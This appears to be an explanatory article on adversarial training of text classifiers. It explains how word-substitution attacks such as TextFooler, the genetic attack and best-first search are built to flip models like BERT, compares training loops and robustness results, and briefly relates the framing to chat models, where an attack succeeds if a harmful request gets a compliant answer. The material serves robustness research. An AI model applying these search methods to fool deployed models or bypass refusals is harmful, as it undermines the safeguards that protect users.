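# Adversarial training with word and token substitutions, and why it may not generalise to unseen attacks

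## Adversarial examples and adversarial training in text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model fails on it, although the correct answer has not changed. In adversarial training, developers try to make a machine-learning model harder to fool by training it on such examples together with ordinary inputs, each paired with its correct answer. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, where the alteration is faint noise. In text, the attacker changes words or tokens, the units into which a model divides its input. A model trained this way usually resists the attack that produced its training examples, but how well it resists other attacks is much less certain.

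### A film review whose label flips

A text classifier assigns a label to a text. In sentiment analysis, a common test case in this literature, the text is often a film review and the label is "positive" or "negative". *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a short example in which a classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "Perfect" was replaced with "Spotless", the classifier labelled the text negative with 100% confidence.

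The classifier first splits the review into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For each token it looks up an embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers. A neural network then combines the vectors. The simplest model tested in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) averages the word vectors and passes the average through two further layers; BERT has many more. The network produces a score for each label, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. "Perfect" and "spotless" have different vectors, so the network receives different inputs for the two reviews, and ordinary training does not guarantee that it will give both the same label.

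The loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. For the original review, the loss is about 0.01. For the altered one, the model's probability for "negative" rounds to 100%, so its probability for "positive" is at most 0.5% and the loss is above 5. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, until the average loss over many labelled examples is low.

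### The min-max objective

Ordinary training lowers the loss on texts as they stand. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, changed the target: an adversary may first alter each input within stated limits, and training must lower the loss on the result. Adapted to text, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\;\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

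Here $x$ is a text, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of labelled texts. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$, which in practice means the average over the training examples. The perturbation set $S(x)$ contains $x$ and all its allowed alterations, and $x'$ is any member of that set. $L$ is the loss, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. In the original version for images, the adversary adds a small change $\delta$ to the pixel values, and the loss is $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$. Words can't be altered by adding a small number, so for text the adversary chooses $x'$ from $S(x)$ instead.

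The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed version of a text with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses the parameters that minimise the average of those highest losses. If the perturbation set of the review above held only the "perfect" and "spotless" versions, ordinary training would count a loss of 0.01 for the review, while min-max training would count the loss above 5. Once the parameters have been updated to lower the loss on "spotless", another version may then have the highest loss, so the trainer has to solve the inner problem again.

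In practice, developers usually also keep the ordinary loss. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, add the loss on the original text to the loss on its adversarial version, with equal weight. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, also split the weight evenly, to balance robustness against accuracy on unaltered text. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) describes the min-max form as the common formulation of recent methods.

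Mądry and colleagues preferred the min-max formulation because it describes a class of attacks rather than a particular one. If the highest loss in $S(x)$, the set of allowed versions of the input $x$, is low enough, no allowed version fools the model, whatever search procedure an attacker uses. But this guarantee holds only if training finds the maximum loss or comes close to it, and only for inputs in $S(x)$. Both conditions are harder to meet for text than for images.

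### Why text differs from images

For an image, the usual perturbation set contains every version in which no pixel value has changed by more than a small amount. People cannot see the difference, so the correct label stays the same. The loss also varies continuously with the pixel values, so an attacker can compute its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, and follow it in small steps while staying within the set. Mądry and colleagues ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that the inner maximum is within practical reach for images, although, as they acknowledge, it does not rule out a rare, much worse point that gradients fail to reach.

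Little of this carries over to text. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that words are discrete, with nothing halfway between "perfect" and "spotless", so the loss has no gradient with respect to a word. An attacker can follow the gradient with respect to the embeddings, but the resulting vectors need not correspond to any text. Readers can also see every change, and replacing a single word can alter the meaning of a whole document.

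For text, someone has to decide which changes preserve the correct answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the possible requirements into four kinds: the altered text keeps its meaning, stays grammatical, overlaps with the original character by character, or does not make a reader suspicious. Which of these matter depends on the use. Grammar matters to a plagiarist, for example, but may not matter to a spammer. Even a change that preserves meaning can change the correct label. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

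Attacks apply such requirements through automatic rules, which can allow substitutions that change the meaning. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, found an existing attack replacing "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a film review. In the largest human evaluation discussed here, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed reviews altered by nine word-level attacks to 378 people. Participants gave 28.14% of the altered texts a different label from the original. They also mislabelled about 11% of unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for roughly 17 percentage points. Participants recovered the right label for 87.5% of the texts from the best attack but only 55.4% from the two worst, which is not far from guessing. Alzantot and colleagues had earlier reported 92.3% agreement with the original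 labels for their own attack, based on 20 volunteers.

Substitutions that reverse a review's meaning are a problem for training as well as testing, because the review keeps its old label and becomes a mislabelled training example. Morris and colleagues found that training on the output of a loosely constrained attack lowered the model's accuracy, while using a stricter version of the same attack did not.

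### Counting the variants

Suppose the perturbation set is settled, and consists of replacing words with listed alternatives (a substitution set). The obvious way to find the inner maximum is to try everything. If a text has $N$ words and each has $M$ substitutes, every position offers $M+1$ choices, because the word may also stay as it is. The choices multiply, and one combination is the original text, which leaves

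$$(M+1)^N - 1$$

variants. Ten words with four substitutes each give $5^{10}-1 = 9{,}765{,}624$. Each variant costs one run of the model, and the trainer would have to repeat the exercise for every training example each time the parameters changed.

Full-length reviews usually have too many possible variants to check them all. For the IMDB film reviews, a standard dataset, Jia and colleagues report a median of $10^{31}$ variants per review and a maximum of $10^{271}$. At a million model runs a second, checking $10^{31}$ variants would take about $3\times10^{17}$ years. A computer can check every variant when the texts are short and the substitution rules are strict. In the set that Ivgi and Berant use for SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, the average sentence has about 28 variants. In other cases, an attack has to search among the variants and can miss some that fool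 the model.

### The three parts of an attack

An attack on a text model therefore has three parts. A transformation generates changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym from a thesaurus. Constraints discard changes that alter the original's meaning or grammar too much. A search method determines which combinations of the remaining changes to try, and in what order. Morris and colleagues' software includes a fourth component, the goal function, which tests whether the attack has succeeded. For a classifier, success usually means a wrong label.

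The transformation and the constraints define the perturbation set, and the search method looks for a text in that set that makes the model fail. Papers that introduce a new attack have often changed both the set and the search method at once, which makes it hard to say why the new attack does better. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) separated the two by running the same search methods in the same three perturbation sets. The table gives part of their results for a BERT classifier and 500 short film reviews, as attack success rates, the share of attempts in which the attack makes the model fail.

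| Search method | Substitutes from word vectors | Substitutes from HowNet | Substitutes from WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the words in random order | 17.6% | 48.8% | 53.4% |
| Greedy: best single swap, repeated | 20.6% | 78.6% | 59.4% |
| Beam search: the eight best candidates kept at each step | 21.8% | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Particle swarm: a population of candidates that improves over rounds | 21.8% | 82.4% | 65.4% |

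HowNet and WordNet are databases of word meanings, and each of the three perturbation sets has its own constraints. In the HowNet column, a better search raises the success rate from 48.8% to 82.4% with the same model and the same allowed changes. In the bottom row, the same search succeeds on anywhere from about a fifth to more than four fifths of the reviews, depending on which changes are allowed. An unseen attack can therefore differ from the one used in training in its search method, its perturbation set, or both, and the min-max guarantee covers at most a change in search method.

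### Measuring robustness

Studies in this literature often report robust accuracy and attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right after an attack. In the strict sense, an input counts only if the model is right on the original and on every member of its perturbation set. Attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds, and it depends on which inputs a study counts. Alzantot and colleagues attacked only reviews that their model had classified correctly, and succeeded on 97% of them. Their model was right on 90% of unaltered test reviews, so the result implies a robust accuracy of about 3%. The success rate would have been different if they had also counted reviews the model had already got wrong.

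The perturbation set of a long text is too large to enumerate, so researchers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Goodfellow (2018) argues in *New CleverHans Feature* that a successful attack proves the model can be fooled on that input, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that a different attack would have worked. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and stronger attacks lower the estimate.

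The upper bound that an attack gives on robust accuracy can be loose. Ivgi and Berant tested one IMDB review classifier with four attacks, all within the same perturbation set. They measured its robust accuracy at 73.1% when the attack sampled variants at random, 70.2% with an established greedy attack, 54.1% with a genetic algorithm and 49.9% with their own search. When they counted a review as robust only if both the greedy attack and their own failed on it, the figure fell to 41.2%. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 41.2% and may be much lower.

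Huang and colleagues used short sentences and allowed at most three changes, so they could measure robustness exactly by checking every variant. They trained small classifiers against HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose its swaps. When the allowed changes were typing errors, with up to 1.4 million variants per sentence, the adversarially trained model scored 74.9% under HotFlip and 25.8% under the full check. A normally trained model scored 36.5% and 10.3%. Adversarial training therefore raised accuracy by about 38 points under HotFlip but by fewer than 16 under the full check. HotFlip missed, for example, the change from "you've seen them a million times" to "you've sern them a million times", which turned a negative label positive. With synonyms instead of typing errors, there were at most 5,136 variants per sentence, and the two scores were close, at 76.8% and 74.6%. Accuracy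 under HotFlip seems to be a reasonably tight upper bound on true robustness when the set of variants is small, but an unreliable one when the set is large, as it usually is for real documents.

Jia and colleagues calculate a lower bound on a model's true accuracy under word substitutions. They enclose the vectors of all the substitutes for each word in a box and calculate how far the network's output could move for any points inside the boxes. If the label stays the same throughout, it holds for every combination of substitutes, and no search is needed. The boxes also contain points that match no text, so the method fails to certify some inputs that are safe. According to Ivgi and Berant, the calculated limits become too loose to be practical in many-layered transformers such as BERT. Most published figures for such models come from attacks and are upper bounds on the true accuracy.

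For a chat model, the aim is to refuse a harmful request however an attacker words it. The perturbation set is therefore every prompt that expresses the request, rather than the label-preserving variants of one text. An attack succeeds when the model complies.

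## Building an adversarial example from word substitutions

Word-substitution attacks differ mainly in where they find substitutes, how strictly they filter them and how they search. The table lists eight attacks that appear often in the literature.

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Search method |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted word vectors | Rank words by deletion, then replace greedily |
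| PWWS | WordNet | Rank words, then replace greedily |
| BAE | Masked language model | Rank words by deletion, then replace greedily |
| A2T | Counter-fitted word vectors | Rank words by gradient, then replace greedily |
| A2T-MLM | Masked language model | Rank words by gradient, then replace greedily |
| Genetic attack | Counter-fitted word vectors | Evolve a population |
| PSO | HowNet | Particle swarm |
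| BFF | Counter-fitted word vectors | Best-first search with backtracking |

### Where the substitutes come from

Ordinary word vectors place words close together when they appear in similar contexts, so "good" has "bad" as a neighbour as well as "great". Counter-fitting adjusts existing vectors by pulling known synonyms together and pushing known antonyms apart, which makes a word's nearest neighbours more likely to be synonyms. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues takes up to eight neighbours within a fixed distance. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which takes up to 50 neighbours whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.) Yoo and Qi's A2T attack takes up to 20 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

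Each word has the same vector in every sentence, so a neighbour may match the wrong sense. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" is a passable substitute for "show" when "show" means "prove", but here "show" means "display".

PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, which groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense. An attack that doesn't know which sense the sentence uses can pick from the wrong set. PSO uses HowNet, which describes each sense through sememes, which are small units of meaning. Two words can share their sememes without being interchangeable, so Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, filtered HowNet's suggestions with word vectors and kept only the five closest for each word.

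A masked language model predicts a hidden word from the words around it. BAE hides a word and uses BERT's most likely predictions as substitutes. These usually suit the grammar and the context, which the other sources ignore, but the model isn't trained to keep the original meaning. For example, "awful" and "superb" fit equally well in "The acting is ___".

Human judgements broadly follow this pattern. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people gave the original label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts and 84.2% of those from a faster version of the genetic attack, both of which use counter-fitted vectors. The figure was 74.8% for PWWS and 63.5% for PSO. Among three attacks built on masked language models, it was 71.1% for BERT-Attack and 55.4% for both BAE and CLARE. The attacks also differ in their constraints and search methods, so the source of substitutes can't fully explain these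 differences.

### Filtering the candidates

The usual first filter is part of speech. A tagger labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, and the attack rejects any substitute whose tag differs from the original word's. TextFooler, BAE, A2T and BFF all apply this check. TextFooler also leaves words such as "the" and "when" unchanged, because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical. Some errors still get through. For example, TextFooler changed "A man with headphones is biking" to "A man with headphones is motorcycle", which Jin and colleagues attribute to "biking" being both a noun and a verb.

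A second filter compares whole texts. A sentence encoder, which is a separate neural network, turns the original and the altered text into one vector each, and the attack rejects the change if their cosine similarity falls below a threshold. TextFooler uses an encoder called the Universal Sentence Encoder. A2T uses a smaller model that needs about a tenth of the memory, and sets the threshold at 0.9. When Jin and colleagues removed this check, TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "diction" in a sentence about computer-animated faces. With the check, it had chosen "affective". Removing it also strengthened the attack, and BERT's accuracy under attack on single-sentence film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. But an altered text shares most of its words with the original, so the two vectors can be close even when one new word reverses a review's verdict.

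Some attacks also use a language model to judge fluency. For a text of $T$ tokens, the model's perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. An awkward word has a low probability and raises the perplexity. Ivgi and Berant reject a substitution that raises perplexity by more than 25% under GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Alzantot and colleagues instead rank the candidates for each position by a language model's score and keep the best four. Fluency checks catch clumsy wording, but "awful" is as fluent as "superb". They also don't catch everything that readers notice. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey identified 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered.

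The last constraint is a cap on the share of words changed. Alzantot and colleagues set it at 20% for film reviews, while A2T and BFF allow 10%. TextFooler has no cap, and against BERT it changed an average of about 6% of the words in full-length film reviews and 22% in short news items.

Researchers disagree about how strict these filters should be. Jin and colleagues asked judges whether each altered text was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to its original. Film-review sentences scored 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues re-evaluated these attacks by asking people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the minimum. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. A grammar checker also found that half of TextFooler's outputs had more errors than their originals. Morris and colleagues argue that people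 may call two texts similar just because few words differ, which would explain much of the gap between the two studies. Asking whether the meaning is preserved is more relevant to adversarial examples, because the original answer has to remain correct.

When Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's thresholds to match human judgements and added the grammar checker, the attack's success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%. Loose constraints also explain TextFooler's apparent lead over the genetic attack. On SNLI, a dataset where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, Jin and colleagues reported success rates of 95.8% for TextFooler and 70.0% for the genetic attack. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same constraints, the genetic search succeeded more often.

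Even strict filters can leave an enormous number of variants. Ivgi and Berant combine the part-of-speech, similarity and perplexity checks with the 10% cap. An average SST-2 sentence has only 2.7 replaceable words and 27.7 variants, but an average IMDB review has 97.3 replaceable words with 3.6 substitutes each, and they estimate $2.27\times10^{64}$ variants. That estimate seems to leave out the cap. Applying the cap to the same averages gives roughly $10^{37}$, still far too many to check.

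Random sampling is a poor way to find variants that fool a model. Yang and colleagues drew 5,000 random variants for each of 1,000 texts, changing up to a quarter of the words. For 90.66% of the IMDB reviews, BERT stayed correct on more than nine in ten variants. But their search method fooled the same model on 89.9% of the reviews it attacked. This suggests that most reviews have at least one adversarial variant, though only a small share of their variants are adversarial.

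### Ranking words and replacing them greedily

TextFooler begins by finding the words that matter most to the classifier. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls:

$$I(w_i) = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $w_i$, and $y$ is the correct label. If deleting $w_i$ changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the score.

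TextFooler then works down the ranking. For each word, it collects the substitutes that pass the filters and runs the classifier on each resulting version of the text. If the classifier mislabels any of them, TextFooler returns the mislabelled version most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it permanently keeps the substitute that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word.

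The ranking makes the attack much more effective. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in random order, BERT's accuracy on single-sentence film reviews was 68.3% under attack, compared with 11.5% with the ranking. TextFooler needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so it can attack a model whose parameters are hidden. But the deletion step requires one run of the model for every word, and the full attack on BERT took 1,134 runs per review for film reviews averaging 215 words.

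BAE uses the same deletion ranking and takes its substitutes from a masked language model. PWWS is also greedy, but it ranks words by combining how much the classifier depends on each word with how much the word's best WordNet synonym lowers the probability of the correct class.

Yoo and Qi designed A2T to be cheap enough for training, where the attack has to run on thousands of texts. It replaces the deletions with a gradient:

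$$I(x_i) = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \right\rVert_1$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th word, $e_i$ is its embedding, and $L$ is the loss. Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_{e_i} L$ is the rate at which the loss changes as one number in the embedding changes. The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of these entries, so a word scores highly if small changes to its embedding would change the loss a lot. If the model splits a word into several tokens, A2T averages over the tokens.

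One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores of all the words. The attacker needs access to the model's internals, which a developer training the model has anyway. The scores are only a guide, because a real substitute's vector may be far from the original and in a direction the gradient gives little information about. A2T therefore still tries the actual substitutes, taking the words in order of importance, and keeps the most damaging one at each position.

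Yoo and Qi timed the attacks on 1,000 IMDB reviews. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, and switching it to the gradient ranking cut this to 8,760. The complete A2T attack, which also uses a smaller sentence encoder, took 5,988 seconds. A2T-MLM uses the same search but takes its substitutes from BERT's masked-word predictions.

### Evolving a population

A greedy search works on one version of the text at a time. Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack keeps a population of 60 altered versions and improves them for up to 20 rounds, called generations.

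1. The attack makes 60 copies of the original and changes one word in each. It chooses the word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and inserts whichever permitted substitute most raises the probability of the wrong label.
2. It runs the classifier on every version. A version's fitness is the probability of the wrong label.
3. If the fittest version already gets the wrong label, the attack returns it. Otherwise that version passes unchanged into the next generation.
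4. To fill the other 59 places, the attack repeatedly draws two parents, with fitter versions more likely to be drawn. The child takes each word from one parent or the other at random.
5. The attack changes one more word in each child, as in the first step, and returns to step 2.

Suppose the original is "The plot is clever and the cast is superb". If one parent has a substitute for "clever" and the other has a substitute for "cast", their child may contain both substitutes or neither. Less fit versions also survive long enough to pass on their substitutions.

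Alzantot and colleagues compared the genetic attack with applying the one-word step greedily to a single text. The greedy version succeeded on 52% of film reviews and changed 19% of the words on average, while the genetic attack succeeded on 97% and changed 14.7%. In one review, the genetic attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier labelled the original review negative with 78% confidence and the altered one positive with 59.8% confidence.

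This method needs many model runs. With four candidates to test for each new version, 20 generations of 60 versions can take about 6,000 runs. Successful attacks on reviews took Alzantot and colleagues an average of 43.5 seconds each. Researchers still use the method. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) follows the same cycle of selecting, recombining and mutating versions of a text.

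PSO also works with a population of candidate texts, called particles, but has no parents or children. It records the most damaging version each particle has reached. In each round, it moves the particle towards that version and towards the best one found by the whole swarm, by copying in some of their words. It also makes occasional random changes.

### Best-first search with backtracking

BFF, the search method of Ivgi and Berant, makes two changes to greedy search. The first reduces the number of model runs per step. Suppose a text has $n$ replaceable words with $K$ substitutes each. A plain greedy search tries every single-word swap before choosing one, which takes $O(n\cdot K)$ runs. BFF tests one random substitute at each position to find the most promising position, then tries all the substitutes there, which takes $O(n+K)$ runs.

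For the average IMDB review, this means about 101 runs per step instead of 350. With the 2,000 runs that Ivgi and Berant allow when they test a model, plain greedy search could complete fewer than six steps, whereas BFF could complete almost 20. However, BFF can miss a vulnerable position if the substitute it samples there happens to be harmless. TextFooler also chooses positions and substitutes separately, but it ranks the positions only once, at the start, while BFF ranks them again after every change.

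The second change is backtracking. BFF keeps every version it has tested in a list ordered by the probability of the correct label. At each step it takes the version with the lowest probability, makes further substitutions to it, and adds the results to the list. If these substitutions don't help, BFF can return to the next-best earlier version.

The film-review sentence shows the difference. Three of its words have one allowed substitute each, and an attack can change at most two of them. The probabilities in the table are invented. The correct label is positive, so an attack succeeds when the probability of "positive" drops below 0.5.

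| Text | Probability of "positive" (invented) |
|---|---|
| The plot is clever and the cast is superb | 0.90 |
| The plot is **ingenious** and the cast is superb | 0.62 |
| The plot is clever and the cast is **terrific** | 0.68 |
| The plot is clever and the **ensemble** is superb | 0.84 |
| The plot is **ingenious** and the cast is **terrific** | 0.57 |
| The plot is **ingenious** and the **ensemble** is superb | 0.60 |
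| The plot is clever and the **ensemble** is **terrific** | 0.44 |

Greedy search tests the three single swaps and keeps "ingenious", which gives the lowest probability, 0.62. It can then add "terrific", which lowers the probability to 0.57, or "ensemble", which lowers it to 0.60. The model still labels both versions correctly, and each already contains the two permitted changes, so the search fails.

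Best-first search also starts with "ingenious" and tests the same two additions. It next takes the versions at 0.57 and 0.60, but neither can change further. The lowest remaining version is the one with only "terrific", at 0.68. Adding "ensemble" to it gives 0.44, and the label flips. Greedy search could not reach this text once it had chosen "ingenious". Best-first search ends up testing all six variants here, so simply testing every variant would have worked just as well. A long review has too many variants for that, so only the search is feasible.

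Ivgi and Berant found that backtracking helps on real texts too. Their attacks succeeded less often without it, especially on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. TextFooler's search found many adversarial examples early on and then levelled off, while BFF kept finding more as its budget grew. With the same permitted substitutions, the same model's robust accuracy on BoolQ was 67.7% under TextFooler's search and 50.2% under BFF.

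Yang and colleagues reached a similar result with a search that keeps several of the most damaging versions at each step. They gave three search methods the same HowNet candidates and constraints, and attacked BERT on 1,000 IMDB reviews. TextFooler's greedy search succeeded on 71.4% of the reviews and changed 8.5% of the words on average. Particle swarm succeeded on 87.1% with 4.3% changed, and their own search on 89.9% with 2.9%. The stronger searches changed fewer words, presumably because they made fewer changes to words that turned out not to matter.

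### When a substitution changes the right answer

A better search does not fix a bad substitution set, and may make its faults more visible. The swap that turned a "compelling" character study into an "unconvincing" one came from TextFooler's substitution set. Both words are adjectives, the new sentence is fluent, and every other word is unchanged, which would explain how the swap passed the filters.

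Whether a substitution changes the right answer can also depend on the task. In one BoolQ passage, the Chevrolet Avalanche was not available under the GMC brand. An attack changed "available" to "affordable", so the passage no longer showed whether a GMC version exists. Jin and colleagues give a similar example from the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not. In a film review, replacing "kid" with "girl" would rarely change the right answer.

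Attacks are also likely to select such faults, because they search for substitutions that change the classifier's output, and a competent classifier's output should change when the meaning is reversed. Even if only a small share of a substitution set reverses the correct label, a search guided by the classifier's output will tend to find those substitutions more often than random sampling would.

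Ivgi and Berant's user study allows this comparison. They asked 25 graduate students in natural language processing to label original texts, random variants, and variants that BFF found. Both kinds of variant used only substitutions from their stricter set. The study covered 100 examples each from SST-2 and BoolQ and 50 from IMDB. Two people labelled each version, and nobody saw more than one version of the same example.

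| Version labelled | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.0% | 98.0% | 89.0% |
| Random variant | 96.0% | 98.0% | 91.5% |
| BFF variant | 94.4% | 96.0% | 83.5% |

Human accuracy was lowest on the BFF variants in all three datasets, as expected if the search favours faulty substitutions. Compared with the original texts, accuracy fell by only 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points on the film reviews, but by 5.5 on BoolQ. Each BoolQ figure is based on about 200 judgements, so chance could account for a gap of several points, and it probably explains why accuracy was higher on random variants than on the originals. Ivgi and Berant conclude that their set preserves labels overall, which seems fair for the film reviews but less secure for BoolQ.

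Mislabelled examples do more harm in training than in a user study. Suppose a classifier correctly gives the "unconvincing" review only a 5% probability of being positive. The training label is still "positive", so the loss is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. Training reduces this loss by adjusting the parameters so that "unconvincing" counts less against a film. Because the attack selects for high loss, it will favour exactly these texts, which the classifier judges correctly despite the wrong label. With enough of them, the classifier learns to disregard the words that show whether a review is positive or negative.

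Yoo and Qi's results are consistent with this. They trained the pretrained models BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets. Training with A2T-MLM, whose substitutes often change the meaning, lowered accuracy on unaltered texts in all eight cases, by up to three percentage points. Training with A2T raised accuracy slightly in six cases and lowered it by less than half a point in the other two.

Mislabelled examples can also distort measurements of robustness. Before any adversarial training, A2T's success rate on IMDB was lower against RoBERTa (34.3%) than against BERT (42.9%). Under A2T-MLM the order reversed, with 81.5% for RoBERTa and 76.6% for BERT. Yoo and Qi suspect that RoBERTa, the more accurate model, more often detected real changes of meaning. If so, the evaluation counted RoBERTa's correct predictions on these examples as failures and BERT's missed changes as robustness.

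## Generating examples before training, during training, or at random

An attack finds adversarial examples for one model, but training on those examples changes the model. A developer therefore has to decide when to run the attack and how often to repeat it. The developer can also skip the search and train on random substitutions. The choice affects both the model's robustness and the training time. In the main published comparison, training took between 1.5 and 280 times as long as usual.

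### Four training loops

Offline augmentation runs the attack once, against a finished model:

1. Train a model on the original texts.
2. Attack that model on every training text, and give each altered text the label of its original.
3. Train a new model on the original and altered texts together.

When adversarial examples are generated before training, both the examples and the attacked model stay fixed. The new model trains on the same altered texts in every epoch (one pass through the training data), even if its weaknesses have changed. Ivgi and Berant note that earlier studies of word substitutions, including those by Alzantot and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues, used only this method.

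Random augmentation needs no model to generate its examples:

1. For each training text, draw a set number of variants at random from its perturbation set.
2. Give each variant the label of its original.
3. Train a model on the originals and the variants.

Generating variants at random takes almost no computation beyond training on the extra data. It also changes the objective, because training on random variants minimises something close to the average loss over the perturbation set, while min-max training minimises the maximum loss.

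Yoo and Qi regenerate the examples once per epoch. Their loop for A2T is:

1. Train for one epoch on the original texts.
2. Shuffle the training texts and attack them one by one, using the model as it now stands. Skip the failed attacks, and stop when the successful ones number 20% of the training set.
3. Train for one epoch on the original texts and the new adversarial examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice, with new adversarial examples each time.

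Here the examples stay fixed for one epoch, so they are slightly out of date by the end of it. They are not refreshed more often because GPU memory is limited. The Universal Sentence Encoder alone can take up to 9 GB, and Yoo and Qi found that they could not run an attack and train BERT on the same GPU at the same time. Generating all the examples before an epoch means every GPU can be used first for the attack and then for training.

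Online augmentation runs the attack at every training step. A model normally processes a small batch of texts before each update to its parameters, and Ivgi and Berant split each batch in two:

1. Draw two half-batches of training texts.
2. Attack every text in one half, using the current parameters, and keep the most damaging variant found for each.
3. Update the parameters on both halves, with equal weight.
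4. Continue until the model has seen every text in both its original and an altered form, which counts as one epoch.

Generating examples during training keeps only the perturbation set and the search method fixed. Of the four loops, this is the closest to the min-max objective, because it searches for the highest loss under the current parameters before each update. A developer can also use random sampling during training. Ivgi and Berant's version draws 1,000 random variants of a text, runs the current model on all of them and keeps the most damaging one.

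### Ivgi and Berant's comparison

Ivgi and Berant compared offline, online and random augmentation by training BERT-base on SST-2 and IMDB, and the larger RoBERTa-large on BoolQ, for three epochs each. A training attack could run the model up to 1,000 times per text. In the test, a text counted as robust only if both BFF and TextFooler failed on it within 2,000 runs of the model. They tested 872 sentences from SST-2 and 1,000 examples from each of the other datasets.

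The table shows robust accuracy, followed in brackets by training time as a multiple of ordinary training time. It leaves out FreeLB, which perturbs word vectors instead of words.

| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 80.5% (×1) | 41.2% (×1) | 50.0% (×1) |
| 1 random variant per text | 83.5% (×1.9) | 50.3% (×1.5) | 52.2% (×2.1) |
| 4 random variants | 83.6% (×3.8) | 57.0% (×4.5) | 58.4% (×5.1) |
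| 8 random variants | 83.3% (×5.4) | 60.9% (×8.0) | 61.3% (×9.3) |
| 12 random variants | 84.2% (×6.3) | 60.1% (×11.5) | 63.0% (×13.2) |
| Offline, TextFooler | 83.5% (×3.0) | 49.0% (×56.1) | 61.5% (×8.6) |
| Offline, BFF | 84.6% (×5.4) | 54.3% (×60.0) | 62.3% (×63.2) |
| Online, worst of 1,000 random variants | 84.9% (×14.8) | 68.5% (×249.3) | 66.0% (×280.4) |
| Online, TextFooler | 84.0% (×3.9) | 67.4% (×58.0) | 65.3% (×28.1) |
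| Online, BFF | 85.3% (×21.1) | 78.9% (×270.7) | 68.7% (×215.9) |

Online BFF gave the best result on every dataset. On IMDB it nearly doubled robust accuracy, from 41.2% to 78.9%, but took about 270 times as long to train as the baseline. Training on twelve random variants per text reached 60.1%, compared with 54.3% for offline BFF, and took about a fifth as long as offline BFF. With all of these methods, accuracy on unaltered texts stayed within one percentage point of the baseline on SST-2 and IMDB, and rose by one or two points on BoolQ.

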